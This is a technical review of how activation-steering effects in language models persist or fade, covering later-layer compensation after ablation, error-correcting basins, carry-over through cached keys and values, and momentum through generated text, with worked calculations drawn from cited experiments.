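Shih, Winnicki and Darve ran the subtraction test on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* Each prompt gave ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, with the answers shuffled so that "dog" might appear with "gato". They built the steering vector, known as a function vector, from the average outputs of a few attention heads on correctly matched examples. Adding it at the end of a shuffled prompt makes the model more likely to do the task.

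They built eight such vectors for each model, from four word-level tasks and different portions of the data, and kept the seven in each model that clearly outperformed matched control directions. In all fourteen cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network. Much of the effect first survived when the subtraction came at layers 22 to 24 of Qwen's 28, and at layers 18 to 25 of Llama's 32.

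Shih and colleagues report no evidence that the model quickly converts the vector into a self-sustaining task state. The vector itself remained necessary until late in the pass. They do not claim to know how the later layers use it, nor do they claim that a lasting task state forms at the depth where the effect starts to survive subtraction. One reason for caution is that the control directions also began to affect the answer, starting between blocks 9 and 15 in Qwen and between blocks 8 and 10 in Llama. The paper describes these depths as similar to those for the task vectors, but by its own figures they are at least seven blocks earlier. The caution is still justified because the control directions, which are unrelated to the task, already affect the answer by the time the task effect survives subtraction, so survival at block 22 need not involve any representation of the task.

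Steady amplification could also produce this pattern. The paper's main Qwen experiment adds the vector at block 7. If "much of the effect" means half, and the subtraction comes 15 blocks later, a w of just under 0.05 per layer would be enough.

A supplementary test shows that the vector's effect depends on later layers. Adding the vector only after the final block produced an effect of −0.03 in Qwen and 0.06 in Llama, compared with 0.54 and 0.82 at the usual layer. On this scale, 1 is the gain from inserting the activations of a correctly matched prompt at every remaining layer. The paper does not base its conclusions on this test because some control vectors missed a preset numerical tolerance, but this comparison used the unchanged vector and did not depend on those controls.

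The vector does not seem to act as an abstract signal for "the correct answer". If it did, its effect should have followed the correct answer when the answer labels were reassigned. Instead, the part of the effect that tracked the assigned meaning was negative in both models (−0.32 in Qwen and −0.25 in Llama), while another part stayed tied to the same literal label.

Natural activations did no better when inserted at only one layer. Replacing the final position's activation with the one from a correctly matched prompt, at the tested layer and every later one, made both models prefer the right answer on all 64 prompts. Replacing it only at the tested layer produced 1.4% of that gain in Qwen and −1.5% in Llama, where the interval included zero. The activation at that layer may have contained too little information about the task, or later layers may have overwritten it with information from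 earlier positions, which still held the shuffled examples. The experiment can't separate these explanations. By contrast, models fine-tuned in the same study to write out a running state did carry an edit to that state into later steps.

### Compensation after ablation

The formula allows w to be negative, and the first evidence that later layers can counteract a change came from ablation, which means deleting a component's output or replacing it with an unrelated one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer raised or lowered the score of the model's top answer.

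In one example, after attention layer 18 was ablated, layer 20 contributed more, and some late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. An earlier study had attributed such backups to dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

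Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's raw score and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, the amount the head itself adds to that score. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. On a million tokens with Pythia-1B, many heads showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete on average. In the individual tokens they examined in a smaller model, Pythia-410M, it varied enormously and sometimes exceeded the original effect, so that the model did better without the head.

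Possibly 30% of the repair came from normalisation alone. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual vector, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that is left:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Here S and S′ are the divisors before and after ablation. Suppose the correct token's score is 15 and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating a head that adds 0.5 to the score then changes it by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss, even though no later layer changes what it computes.

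Rushing and Nanda thought a single explanation for self-repair unlikely. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is one: the compensating components were already opposing the signal before the ablation, and removing the signal merely removes their opposition. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of true and false statements, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons' signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (the natural value) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to −1 (the value from the opposite statement). The contribution of a later component r to the verdict followed a straight line:

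E(λ) = own + γλ

Of 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning the component opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. If a component switched on only after damage, its contribution would have stayed flat and then risen. Beyond λ = −1 the response levelled off, so the linear relationship holds only within the natural range.

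The same equation may explain backups that seem dormant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) defines a dormant backup as a component that has little effect until the main heads are gone. In a well-known circuit for choosing between two names, it reports that ablating three heads reduces the 2.57 margin for the right name by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. In the equation, a dormant backup's own contribution cancels γ at λ = 1, so the component looks inactive in the intact model, but its contribution rises steadily as the signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads of the name circuit in GPT-2 Small, and seven followed the line, all with negative slopes.

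They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, well below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures are hard to compare because the first is for selected components in a true-or-false task and the second is for whole heads on ordinary text.

A standing opposition of this kind to an added vector would act like a negative w. A component between the two layers would write its opposing output while the vector was present, and that output would remain after the vector was subtracted. A component after the second layer would never receive the vector, so it would not write an opposing output. However, Ahmad and colleagues varied a signal that the model had computed itself and mostly kept it within its natural range, while steering vectors often go well beyond that range.

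### Correction in an ordinary pass

Later layers also counteract earlier ones when nobody has intervened. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, averaging over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine between the two contributions was typically −0.3 to −0.15. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern. The pattern emerged during training. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it 5% of the way through, but did at 21%.

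To test whether the next layer was responding to the previous one, they scaled the previous layer's contribution up and down. The next layer's opposition grew almost linearly as they scaled the contribution up to double its original size. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes added to the missing direction instead of opposing it.

They also measured a quantity very close to w. For a small change Δ in a layer's input, they approximated the resulting change as Δ + λΔ, where λ now stands for the layer's response along that direction. In 50 cases with correction, the values of λ for the strongest directions in the previous layer's output clustered around −1, where the layer cancels the change completely, and 0.5, where it reinforces the change by half.

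A single w can therefore be misleading. Suppose v is the sum of two perpendicular parts of equal length, one cancelled (w = −1) and the other reinforced (w = 0.5). Subtracting v one layer later leaves −1 times the cancelled part and 0.5 times the reinforced part. This remainder is 0.79 times as long as v, but its projection on v is −0.25 times the length of v, so measuring only the projection would miss most of it. The measured values of w come from the model's own activity, however, and a steering vector may have a different mix of cancelled and reinforced parts.

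Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering may need large vectors because it has to overcome this correction, which begins to weaken once the previous layer's output is more than doubled, but they did not test this idea on steering. Separate evidence also shows that the size of a change matters. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated an activation at an early layer, usually layer 2, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. In all six models they tested, larger rotations moved the later activation, but small ones barely did. A weak steering vector could therefore fade before the end of the pass without any subtraction.

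The models were also somewhat more sensitive to directions for concepts such as gender or wealth than to mixtures of two such directions. An even mixture of two equally effective directions has to be about 5% larger to have the same effect, according to the paper's fitted formula with a typical exponent of 2.3. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret this as error correction that leaves meaningful directions alone, but they acknowledge that something else could cause the insensitivity to small changes, such as broad regions of activation space that draw nearby activations in.

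### Error-correcting basins

Finlayson and colleagues looked for such regions directly, in Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 8B Instruct, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They took an activation x, traced a circle through it, and passed the points on the circle through a block of layers:

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (u sin θ + x̂ cos θ)

Here x̂ is x scaled to length one, u is a direction perpendicular to it, and θ is the angle of rotation. Every point is equally far from the origin, so the outputs differ only because of direction. The layers compress a region when neighbouring points in it produce outputs that are relatively close together, and a small change to the activation there has little effect. They stretch a region when those outputs are far apart, and a basin is a compressed region with stretched borders.

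A stretched barrier usually separated two activations from natural text, while artificial activations with similar statistics usually shared one basin. In the three models with reported results for this test, barrier height distinguished natural from artificial pairs with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the experiments isolated the MLP layers by removing all context except the start-of-text token, so they provide less evidence about correction through attention.

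Finlayson and colleagues inserted sets of 128 artificial activations at different layers. At first the activations grew or shrank in length at unusual rates, but over later layers their growth approached that of natural activations. The researchers take this as a sign that the layers move artificial activations into more natural regions. They did not measure the distance to the activation that an undisturbed run would have had, so the result isn't evidence of recovery in the sense used here. A steered activation could end up in a natural region other than the one it would have reached without steering, and the model would then write fluent text with the behaviour changed.

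In one explanation of steering, a small push leaves the activation in its original basin, where later layers correct it, while a larger push carries it over a barrier into another basin. The researchers who proposed this tested it by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, choosing the strength separately for each token so that the activation landed at the lowest point of the neighbouring basin. On 10,000 tokens of web text, the most probable next token was Chinese 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% with the best fixed strength. The gain is small but statistically significant, and it supports the idea that the basin's position matters. The researchers did not test whether the activation would stay in the new basin if they subtracted the vector at a later layer.

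Basins would also complicate the add-then-subtract test. In a one-dimensional sketch, the original basin is centred at 0, the new one is centred at 1, and the barrier between them is at b. Adding a vector of length s moves the activation across the barrier if s > b, and the following layers then carry it to 1. Subtracting the vector moves it to 1 − s, which is still beyond the barrier only if s < 1 − b. Both conditions can hold only if b < 0.5.

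With the barrier at 0.5 and s = 0.6, the activation settles at 1, drops to 0.4 when the vector is subtracted, and returns to 0. With the barrier at 0.3, the same subtraction leaves the activation above the barrier, so it returns to 1. The early subtractions by Shih and colleagues could therefore have erased the effect even if the layers had already moved the activation into a new basin. Recording the activation just before the subtraction, at several steering strengths, would help to show whether it had settled in a basin, because its position would then barely depend on s.

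## Persistence through cached keys and values

Keys and values computed under steering stay in the cache after the experimenter removes the hook. The hook's layer determines which of them differ from those in the baseline run and how the difference can propagate through later tokens.

### From one position to the next

Suppose a hook adds a vector to the output of layer 3 in a six-layer model, at a single position p, and is removed before the next token. Layers 1 to 3 have already computed their keys and values for p, so those match the baseline run. Layers 4 to 6 compute altered keys and values from the steered residual stream.

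The next token passes through layers 1 to 3 exactly as in the baseline run, because every entry it attends to there is unaltered. Its key and value in layer 4 are also unaltered, since they come from the output of layer 3. But attention in layer 4 reads the altered entry at p, so the layer's output differs from baseline. From layer 5 upwards, the new token's own entries are altered too, and the token after it reads altered entries at both positions in those layers.

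| Position | Entries in layers 1–3 | Entries in layer 4 | Entries in layers 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (steered) | Baseline | Altered | Altered |
| p + 1 and later (not steered) | Baseline | Baseline | Altered |

The layer where a vector is added therefore limits how its effect can persist. A vector added after the last layer changes no keys or values, so its effect can persist only through the token the model generates. A vector added one layer earlier changes only the last layer's keys and values at p. Later tokens can attend to these, but doing so doesn't change their own keys and values.

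Altered keys and altered values work differently. If position p receives a share s of a later token's attention, changing its value by Δv shifts the attention output by s·Δv. Changing its key so that q·k/√d rises by δ changes the share itself:

s′ = s·e^δ / (1 + s(e^δ − 1))

With s = 0.05 and δ = 0.5, the share rises to 0.08, and the other positions lose what p gains.

How long an intervention's effect lasts through the cache depends on the model and the behaviour, not just the architecture, because two effects oppose each other. If attention were spread evenly, a single altered entry's share would fall from 1/50 to 1/500 as the text grew from 50 to 500 tokens. But the tokens in between would add altered entries of their own.

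### A check in the lower layers

The table provides a test of whether the experimenter removed the intervention. Suppose the hook changed the output of layer a. If both runs contain the same text, every activation up to and including the output of layer a must equal its baseline value at later positions.

The proof goes layer by layer. The input to layer 1 depends only on the tokens and their positions, which are the same in both runs. Each layer's output at a position depends only on the previous layer's outputs at that position and earlier ones, so if those match the baseline, the new output does too. This holds until layer a + 1 reads the steered stream at p.

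The pattern of the difference helps to identify why a check failed. If the hook is still attached, the difference first appears in the output of layer a and equals the steering vector, c·v. An experimenter who compared only the layers below a would miss it. A difference at layer 1 suggests that the tokens or their position numbers don't match. Small differences with no consistent direction are probably rounding errors, which the experimenter can check by comparing them with the differences between two baseline runs.

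The check can't detect a second hook left on at a higher layer, where the activations should differ from baseline anyway. If the experimenter steered several layers, a is the lowest of them.

Small rounding differences in the cache can change a model's continuation. *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (2026) compared caches built token by token with caches of the same text built in a single parallel pass, both in 16-bit arithmetic. Without any steering, the continuations diverged in 166 of 200 cases. The experimenters then exchanged the complete caches in 32 selected cases, and the divergence followed the cache. A steered cache and its clean counterpart must therefore be built by the same procedure, or exchanging them will partly measure the effect of how they were built.

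### Exchanging cache entries

An experimenter can find out which cached entries carry an effect by swapping them between a steered run and a clean run on the same text. Putting steered entries into the clean run tests whether they are enough to produce the effect, while putting clean entries into the steered run tests whether the effect depends on the entries they replace.

Let Y_off be the outcome with a clean cache and Y_on the outcome with a steered one. For a set of entries S, the two tests give

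transfer(S) = [Y(only S steered) − Y_off] / [Y_on − Y_off]

rescue(S) = [Y_on − Y(all but S steered)] / [Y_on − Y_off]

Transfer and rescue can differ. If two entries each carry the whole effect, each has a transfer of 1 but a rescue of 0, because the other entry is enough to produce the effect. If the effect requires both entries, each has a transfer of 0 and a rescue of 1. An experimenter who measured only one could conclude that an important entry did nothing.

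A clean cache with only S steered is the same as a steered cache with everything except S restored, so transfer(S) equals 1 minus the rescue of the remaining entries. Measuring transfer(S) therefore also gives the rescue of those entries without another experiment.

The best time to exchange the entry at p is immediately after the hook is removed. Once later tokens have attended to the altered entry, their own cached entries are altered too. Restoring p then leaves those in place, so the rescue will be too low.

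### A change from 17 to 15

In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked Qwen3-4B to pick an integer from 1 to 30, and it chose 17. When they increased the activation of one MLP neuron in layer 29 from −9.86 to −8.04 at the last position before the answer, the model answered 15. A neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so this change amounts to adding a small steering vector.

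Both answers begin with "1", and Huang and Liu removed the hook before the model processed that digit. The text was therefore identical in both runs when the model chose the second digit. The runs differed only in the cached keys and values at the edited position in layers 30 to 35 (of 36 layers, numbered from 0). The saved tensors show that the entries in layers 0 to 29 and at all earlier positions had not changed.

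The outcome was m = ln(P(7)/P(5)) for the second digit. A positive m favours 7.

| Cache when the model processes "1" | m | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | +0.390 | 17 |
| Steered | −0.030 | 15 |
| Clean, with steered entries in layers 32–33 | +0.104 | 17 |
| Steered, with clean entries in layers 32–33 | +0.257 | 17 |

Replacing the entries in all six layers necessarily reproduced the other run exactly. Layers 32 and 33 had a transfer of 0.285/0.420 and a rescue of 0.287/0.420, both about 68%. Because these values are almost equal, the two layers must have acted nearly independently of the other four, which together account for the remaining 32%. Huang and Liu also tested layers 30–31 and 34–35 as pairs, and both pairs contributed.

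Counting answers instead of measuring m would have been misleading, because the steered run was only 0.03 away from a tie and the clean run was 0.39 away. A change of the same size could therefore flip the steered run's answer but not the clean run's. Clean entries in any one of the three pairs of layers brought back 17, while steered entries in any one pair failed to produce 15. Judging by the answers alone, every pair would have seemed necessary and no single pair sufficient.

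Exchanging only the values in layers 32 and 33 moved m by about 54% of the full effect, and exchanging only the keys in those layers moved it by about 14%. Most of the carry-over in this case therefore came from the information that attention passed from the edited position to the later token, and a smaller part came from how strongly the later token attended to that position.

Huang and Liu then examined what happened to the information after attention had read it. In the steered run, they replaced the output of one attention head in layer 33 with its output from a run with clean values in layers 32 and 33. This raised m by 0.153. Replacing the outputs of the other 31 heads in that layer raised it by only 0.034, although the two replacements had almost the same immediate effect on the scores for 7 and 5. The difference came from the MLPs in the last two layers. When they held the outputs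 of those MLPs fixed, the gap between the two effects shrank from 0.119 to 0.0025. The size of a cached change therefore does not reliably predict its effect on the output, because later layers may amplify the change or let it pass unchanged.

Huang and Liu chose this prompt after measuring 199 conditions across 18 prompts, because it was the only one in which the most probable answer changed, from 17 to 15. Its two leading answers were unusually close, with a log-odds gap of 0.39 compared with a median of 19.8 across the prompts. On a new prompt, a 5% larger edit lowered m from 10.93 to 10.57, and on another, the original edit lowered it from 5.85 to 5.44. These effects are about as large as the effect on the first prompt, but the answer stayed at 17 both times. The evidence for cache carry-over is consistent across the three prompts, but it covers only one model and one token after removal.

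### Moving a score and changing an answer

Other exchange experiments, using caches that differ because of earlier text rather than steering, show the same gap between scores and answers. *Written as a Record, Read as an Address* (2026) transplanted cached entries for an operation in Llama 3.2 1B. In all 32 families of problems, the scores moved towards the answer from the run that supplied the entries, but the model gave that answer in only one family.

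A changed answer may also mean that the swap damaged the computation. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), models computed answers while processing rows of meaningless dots, and the experimenters swapped only the cached entries at the dots. In 409 pairs of equation problems, the answer changed 34.7% of the time but became the donor's answer only 6.4% of the time. Counting every change as a successful transfer would overstate how much information the entries carry.

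The effect was much more consistent in *Context or Knowledge* (2026), where two runs contained the same question and answer but different documents. In all four models tested, exchanging the cached entries for the question and answer made the model's later report of its source follow the run that supplied the entries. Putting a run's own entries back, as a control for disturbance from the exchange itself, changed nothing.

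In hybrid models, exchanging only the keys and values may miss part of the effect. *LatentPort* (2026) transferred the state of a 4-billion-parameter hybrid model to a 9-billion-parameter one and found that the recurrent state carried useful information about the document that was not in the keys and values.

### Editing a hidden bit

The experiments described so far changed a preference or a score. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, the study that subtracted function vectors at later layers, also tested whether a model would continue calculating from an altered cached entry. Shih, Winnicki and Darve fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. A state has a visible part, which depends only on which moves have occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order.

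They used two sets of rules, the quaternion group Q8 and the dihedral group D8. The eight elements of Q8 are ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k. The letter can serve as the visible part and the sign as the hidden bit. Since i·j = k but j·i = −k, reversing the order of these two moves changes the sign but not the letter.

The edit changed the sign inside the model while leaving the written state alone. At the token for the current hidden bit, Shih and colleagues changed the residual stream entering layer 12:

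z′ = z + Π(μ(s′) − μ(s))

Here μ(s) is the average activation for the state on the page, μ(s′) is the average for the same state with the opposite bit, and Π projects their difference onto a 16-dimensional subspace for the hidden bit. If the state on the page is k and the edit changes it to −k in the activations, the move i should lead to i·(−k) = j instead of i·k = −j.

The model writes the visible part of the next state before its hidden bit, so it computes that bit at a later position than the edited one and can get the edited value only through attention. When the model was given the correct trace up to the edit, the next hidden bit matched the edited state on 80% of items in Q8 and 91% in D8. Edits along the same number of random directions produced a match on about 2%.

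In both groups, changing the sign of a state always changes the sign of the next one, so the edit could have succeeded by making the model flip whatever bit it was about to write. To rule this out, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state fixed and swapped the upcoming move for one that should give the opposite bit. For example, from −k, the move i leads to j, but −i leads to −j. The model wrote the bit that fit the actual move more often than the opposite bit, by a margin of 0.57 in Q8 and 0.68 in D8. With only two possible bits, this means it was right about 79% and 84% of the time.

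They also copied in an activation from another run in which the next hidden bit differed from the one now required. The model followed the current move on 80% of items in Q8 and 90% in D8, and followed the copied run's continuation on the rest. It was therefore mostly using the cached entry as a state to calculate from rather than as a stored answer.

In Q8, blocking attention in layer 22 from the later position to the edited token removed 94% of the model's preference for the edited state. Blocking attention to the visible part of the state instead left that preference almost unchanged. In D8, the same connection accounted for only 24% of the preference, and a fixed set of four connections accounted for 69%.

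The result depended on training. The same edit had no reliable effect on the original model or on one fine-tuned to give only the final state, even though the hidden bit could be read perfectly at the edited token in both models. An altered entry can stay in the cache without affecting the calculation if the model has not learned to use it. Shih and colleagues got agreement of 93% and 94% in a second model, Mistral 7B, with the right training.

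To see how long the change lasted, they had Qwen write a trace and edited one of its tokens. They kept only the traces that were correct up to the edited token, which were 46% of the traces in Q8 and 77% in D8.

| What follows the edited state | Q8 | D8 |
|---|---|---|
| Next hidden bit | 66% | 90% |
| Hidden bit two states later | 73% | 86% |
| Hidden bit three states later | 70% | 86% |
| Hidden bit four states later | 70% | 85% |
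| Final answer | 72% | 85% |

The change hardly fades, but only the first row isolates the cache's effect. In the later rows, the hidden bits the model has written also follow from the edited state, so text carry-over could explain some or all of the persistence over the three further states.

### Steering by editing the cache

An experimenter can also skip the residual stream and change the cache directly. Belitsky and colleagues did this to make small models reason step by step. After the model had processed the prompt, they changed the keys and values at one position in every layer l:

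K′ₗ = Kₗ + cᵏ·Sᵏₗ

V′ₗ = Vₗ + cᵛ·Sᵛₗ

Sᵏ and Sᵛ are the mean differences in keys and values between prompts whose worked examples showed the reasoning and prompts whose examples gave only the answer. The coefficients cᵏ and cᵛ set the strength of the intervention.

Belitsky and colleagues edited the cache entries of the prompt's last token. The model chooses the first word of its answer during the pass that computes these entries, so editing them afterwards can't affect that word. They therefore added a neutral token, such as a line break, after the edited one. The model processes this token with the altered cache and then chooses its first word. Since the edit reaches every layer, there are no clean lower layers after it, and the lower-layer check doesn't apply.

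The experiments covered six models of 360 million to 8 billion parameters, tested on grade-school mathematics, science questions and two kinds of common-sense question. The edit made the answers 1.8 to 4 times as long on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it raised the average from 156 tokens to 297, while asking the model to think step by step raised it to only 175.

The effect on accuracy was smaller. When the model chose the most probable token at each step, accuracy rose in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and test, but often by only a point or two. With random sampling, it rose in 14. The one-time edit also beat a steering vector added at every generated token in 19 of the 24, so continuous steering was not necessary for this behaviour.

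The edit could also control the form of the reasoning. SmolLM2-360M used the intended style on 95% of 20 science questions when the vector came from either numbered steps or chains of cause and effect, and on 90% when it came from analogies. For two less common formats, the rates were only 35% and 15%.

In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) used a similar edit, applied only to the values, to make Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B write more careful code. When he also changed the keys at full strength, only 27% of the outputs were coherent. Both models rotate their keys according to position, and he argues that adding keys rotated for different positions scrambles them. Belitsky and colleagues changed keys too, but only at a single position and with small coefficients of up to 0.4. In their test on Llama 3.2 1B, the strength of the key edit made little difference to accuracy. Most of the effect in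 Huang and Liu's experiment also came from the values, so the evidence so far suggests that values are the main source.

The evidence on which layers matter is less consistent. Pustovit's edit raised a score for defensive coding from 0.60 to 1.93 in Qwen, and editing only the middle third of the layers had the same effect. Editing the last third barely changed the score in either model. This suggests that steering at a late layer might leave little in the cache, since it alters only the entries for later layers. But Huang and Liu's edit altered only the last six of 36 layers and still changed a digit. Both results could hold if a late change can decide between two nearly tied tokens but can't set the style of a whole program. Pustovit's test could also have missed a small effect, since it used only 15 coding tasks.

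These edits happen once, but the altered entry stays in the cache for the whole answer, and every new token can attend to it. The long answers therefore can't be used to determine how long an effect would last after the alteration was removed. An experimenter could test this by subtracting cᵏ·Sᵏ and cᵛ·Sᵛ from the edited entry after, say, 20 tokens, but the removal would be only partial because the tokens written in the meantime would still have altered entries.

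## Persistence through the generated text

The other way an effect can outlast steering is through the generated text. As in the Lisbon example, a model tends to continue in the manner of what it has already written, even with a clean cache.

A toy calculation shows how long text alone could keep an effect going. Suppose an unsteered model takes account only of its last sentence. After a French sentence it switches to English with probability a, and after an English sentence it switches to French with probability b. If D(n) is the difference between the released and baseline runs in the chance of writing French, n sentences after removal, then

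D(n) = (1 − a − b)ⁿ · D(0)

With a = 0.02 and b = 0.001, the difference halves about every 33 sentences. With a = 0.5 instead, it halves about every sentence. Steering sets only D(0), and how fast the difference then shrinks depends on how the model writes without steering. Real models condition on much more than one sentence, but the same reasoning suggests why one behaviour could last for pages after steering ends and another for only a line.

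### How one word can set a passage

Steering a single position can have a large effect if that position determines how a passage begins. *VERS* steers Qwen3-1.7B at the breaks between paragraphs of its reasoning, where the next word often determines whether the model starts checking its work ("Wait") or continues with the solution ("Therefore"). The steering vector pushes the model towards continuing. On the 1,319 questions of GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, this made answers 45.8% shorter and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. As described earlier, the direct effect fell mostly on the token right after each break, so much of the shortening probably came from the words that opened each paragraph. Tiny changes at hundreds of later tokens could also add up.

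Generated text can also make side effects persist. On competition problems, the model switched into Chinese in 37% of runs when steered at full strength with a vector meant only to reduce checking. If the steering had then stopped, the Chinese text already generated could have kept the model writing in Chinese.

Steering after the last layer can persist only through the generated text, because it leaves the cache unaltered. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors for different layers that reproduced much of the improvement from full fine-tuning. The last-layer vector acted mostly on the first token of the answer, where it made words such as "To" and "Step" more likely. An answer that opens with "Step" will probably continue as a worked solution without further steering.

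However, the effect persists this way only if the first word limits what can follow. Few natural continuations follow "Sorry" except a refusal or an apology. In Scalena and colleagues' experiment, the model could still continue in English after the ambiguous word "Due".

The effects of a cache intervention can also persist through the generated text. Belitsky and colleagues argue that their one-time cache edit is more stable than ordinary steering, whose effects "can amplify across layers and timesteps" when the experimenter repeats the intervention at every token. Their method avoids this repetition, but the first words the model writes after the edit still enter the context and influence later words. By the end of a long answer, the model might keep reasoning step by step even if the experimenter restored the original cache entry, because the text already contains several steps.

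### The two-by-two test

To measure how much of the effect persists through the cache and how much through the text, an experimenter can vary the two independently. Suppose the cheerful-tone vector from the earlier example is on for the first 20 tokens of an answer. The experimenter saves those 20 tokens and the first 20 tokens of a baseline run on the same prompt, then runs each opening through the model twice, once with the vector on and once with it off.

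| Condition | Opening fed to the model | Hook while the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Baseline | Off |
| Cache only | Baseline | On |
| Text only | Cheerful | Off |
| Both | Cheerful | On |

In every condition, the experimenter starts with an empty cache, teacher-forces the chosen opening, detaches the hook and lets the model continue. The text-only condition is the same as re-encoding the steered text. When the hook is on, it must cover the same positions as in the original run, from the last prompt token to the nineteenth token of the opening.

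The "both" and "neither" conditions also serve as checks on the procedure. Apart from rounding, "both" should reproduce the released run and "neither" should reproduce the baseline run. If either doesn't, the experimenter has probably placed the hook at the wrong positions or built the caches differently from the original runs.

The cache-only condition needs the most careful interpretation. Keys and values belong to particular tokens, so the experimenter can't pair the cache from the cheerful opening with the words of the baseline one. Instead, the hook steers the model while it processes the baseline words. The result shows how the steering would have affected the rest of the answer if it had not changed the opening. This condition also combines neutral words with activations pushed towards cheerfulness, a combination the model might rarely produce by itself. If the hook deletes a direction,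 it also makes a different change to each opening.

### Dividing up the effect

Let Y be the share of continuations that a classifier marks as cheerful, leaving out the 20-token openings. Suppose the four conditions give these results:

| | Baseline opening | Cheerful opening |
|---|---|---|
| Clean cache | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Steered cache | 0.20 | 0.85 |

The total effect is 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75, which splits into three parts:

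cache = 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10

text = 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50

interaction = 0.85 − 0.20 − 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.15

The steered cache adds 0.10 after a neutral opening but 0.25 after a cheerful one. This difference is the interaction, and it cannot be attributed to the cache or the text alone. If an experimenter runs only the released and re-encoded conditions, they differ by 0.25, and the cache appears to carry a third of the effect. It appears to carry only 13% if the experimenter instead runs just the cache-only and baseline conditions. A paper that gives a single figure for cache carry-over therefore also has to state which opening was used.

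The split also depends on the scale. In this example, the text contributes about the same share of the total on both scales (67% on the original scale and 66% in log-odds), but moving to log-odds raises the cache's share from 13% to 21% and lowers the interaction's from 20% to 13%.

The interaction is also the hardest part to measure because its estimate combines the sampling error of all four conditions. With 100 independent answers per condition, its 95% interval would run from about zero to 0.30.

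Experimenters can cleanly separate the effect of the cache from the effect of the generated text only at the next token, unless they teacher-force the same continuation in every condition. If they scored the model after it had freely written 200 tokens, the measured cache carry-over would include the effect of any cheerful text that the steered cache had caused.

### Releasing a driven neuron

Liu's release tests on the arithmetic neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and the language neuron in Qwen3 4B come close to this design. Driving a neuron means pushing the residual stream along the direction the neuron normally writes to. For example, "3 + 4 =" leads to "3 × 4 = 12" when the arithmetic neuron is driven.

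Both effects were strong while the drive was on. The language neuron switched the model to Chinese even when the prompt told it to answer only in English, and the arithmetic neuron made it multiply even after worked examples of addition. For each neuron, Liu also drove ten random neurons from the same layer, and none produced the target behaviour. If the two effects differ after release, it is therefore unlikely to be because one neuron had no real effect.

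After release, the arithmetic change mostly reverted (0.08 to 0.33 remained), while the Chinese output persisted. The release and forced-opening results for Chinese cover three of the four conditions in the two-by-two design, if the forced openings resembled those the driven model wrote.

| Opening | Cache | Continued in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Clean | 0 of 12 |
| Chinese | Clean | 11 of 12 |
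| Chinese | Built with the neuron driven | 0.83 to 1.0 |

The experiment lacks a condition in which the model processes a baseline opening while the neuron is driven. Without that condition, we can estimate the effect of the text, but we can't separate the effect of the cache from the interaction between text and cache.

Liu also used a counter-drive, which pushes the neuron in the opposite direction after release. If the original drive had put the model into a second, self-sustaining state, a strong enough opposite push should knock the model out of it, and the model should then stay in English. If the text is responsible, the push removes none of the Chinese already in the context, so the model should keep writing Chinese or return to it once the push ends. Liu reports that the counter-drive and the forced opening both supported the text explanation, and calls the effect "in-context momentum".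 The paper gives rates only for the forced opening, so that test is the main evidence.

The architecture supports Liu's conclusion in one respect. Only the cache and the text carry information forward, so a "held state" could only mean that altered cache entries kept reactivating the neuron. The forced opening worked without any such entries.

### Why the arithmetic reverted

In another test, Liu scored complete answers as fixed strings instead of letting the model write freely. The log-probability of the product minus that of the sum was −3.5 without the drive and at best about −0.4 with it, so even then the product was only about two-thirds as likely as the sum. Yet the model switched to multiplication when it wrote freely.

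Liu concludes that the drive causes part of the switch and that free writing completes it, likely because the model first writes something like "3 × 4", after which 12 is the obvious answer. However, Liu notes that the comparison is flawed because products tend to have more digits than sums, which lowers their probability regardless of the neuron's activation.

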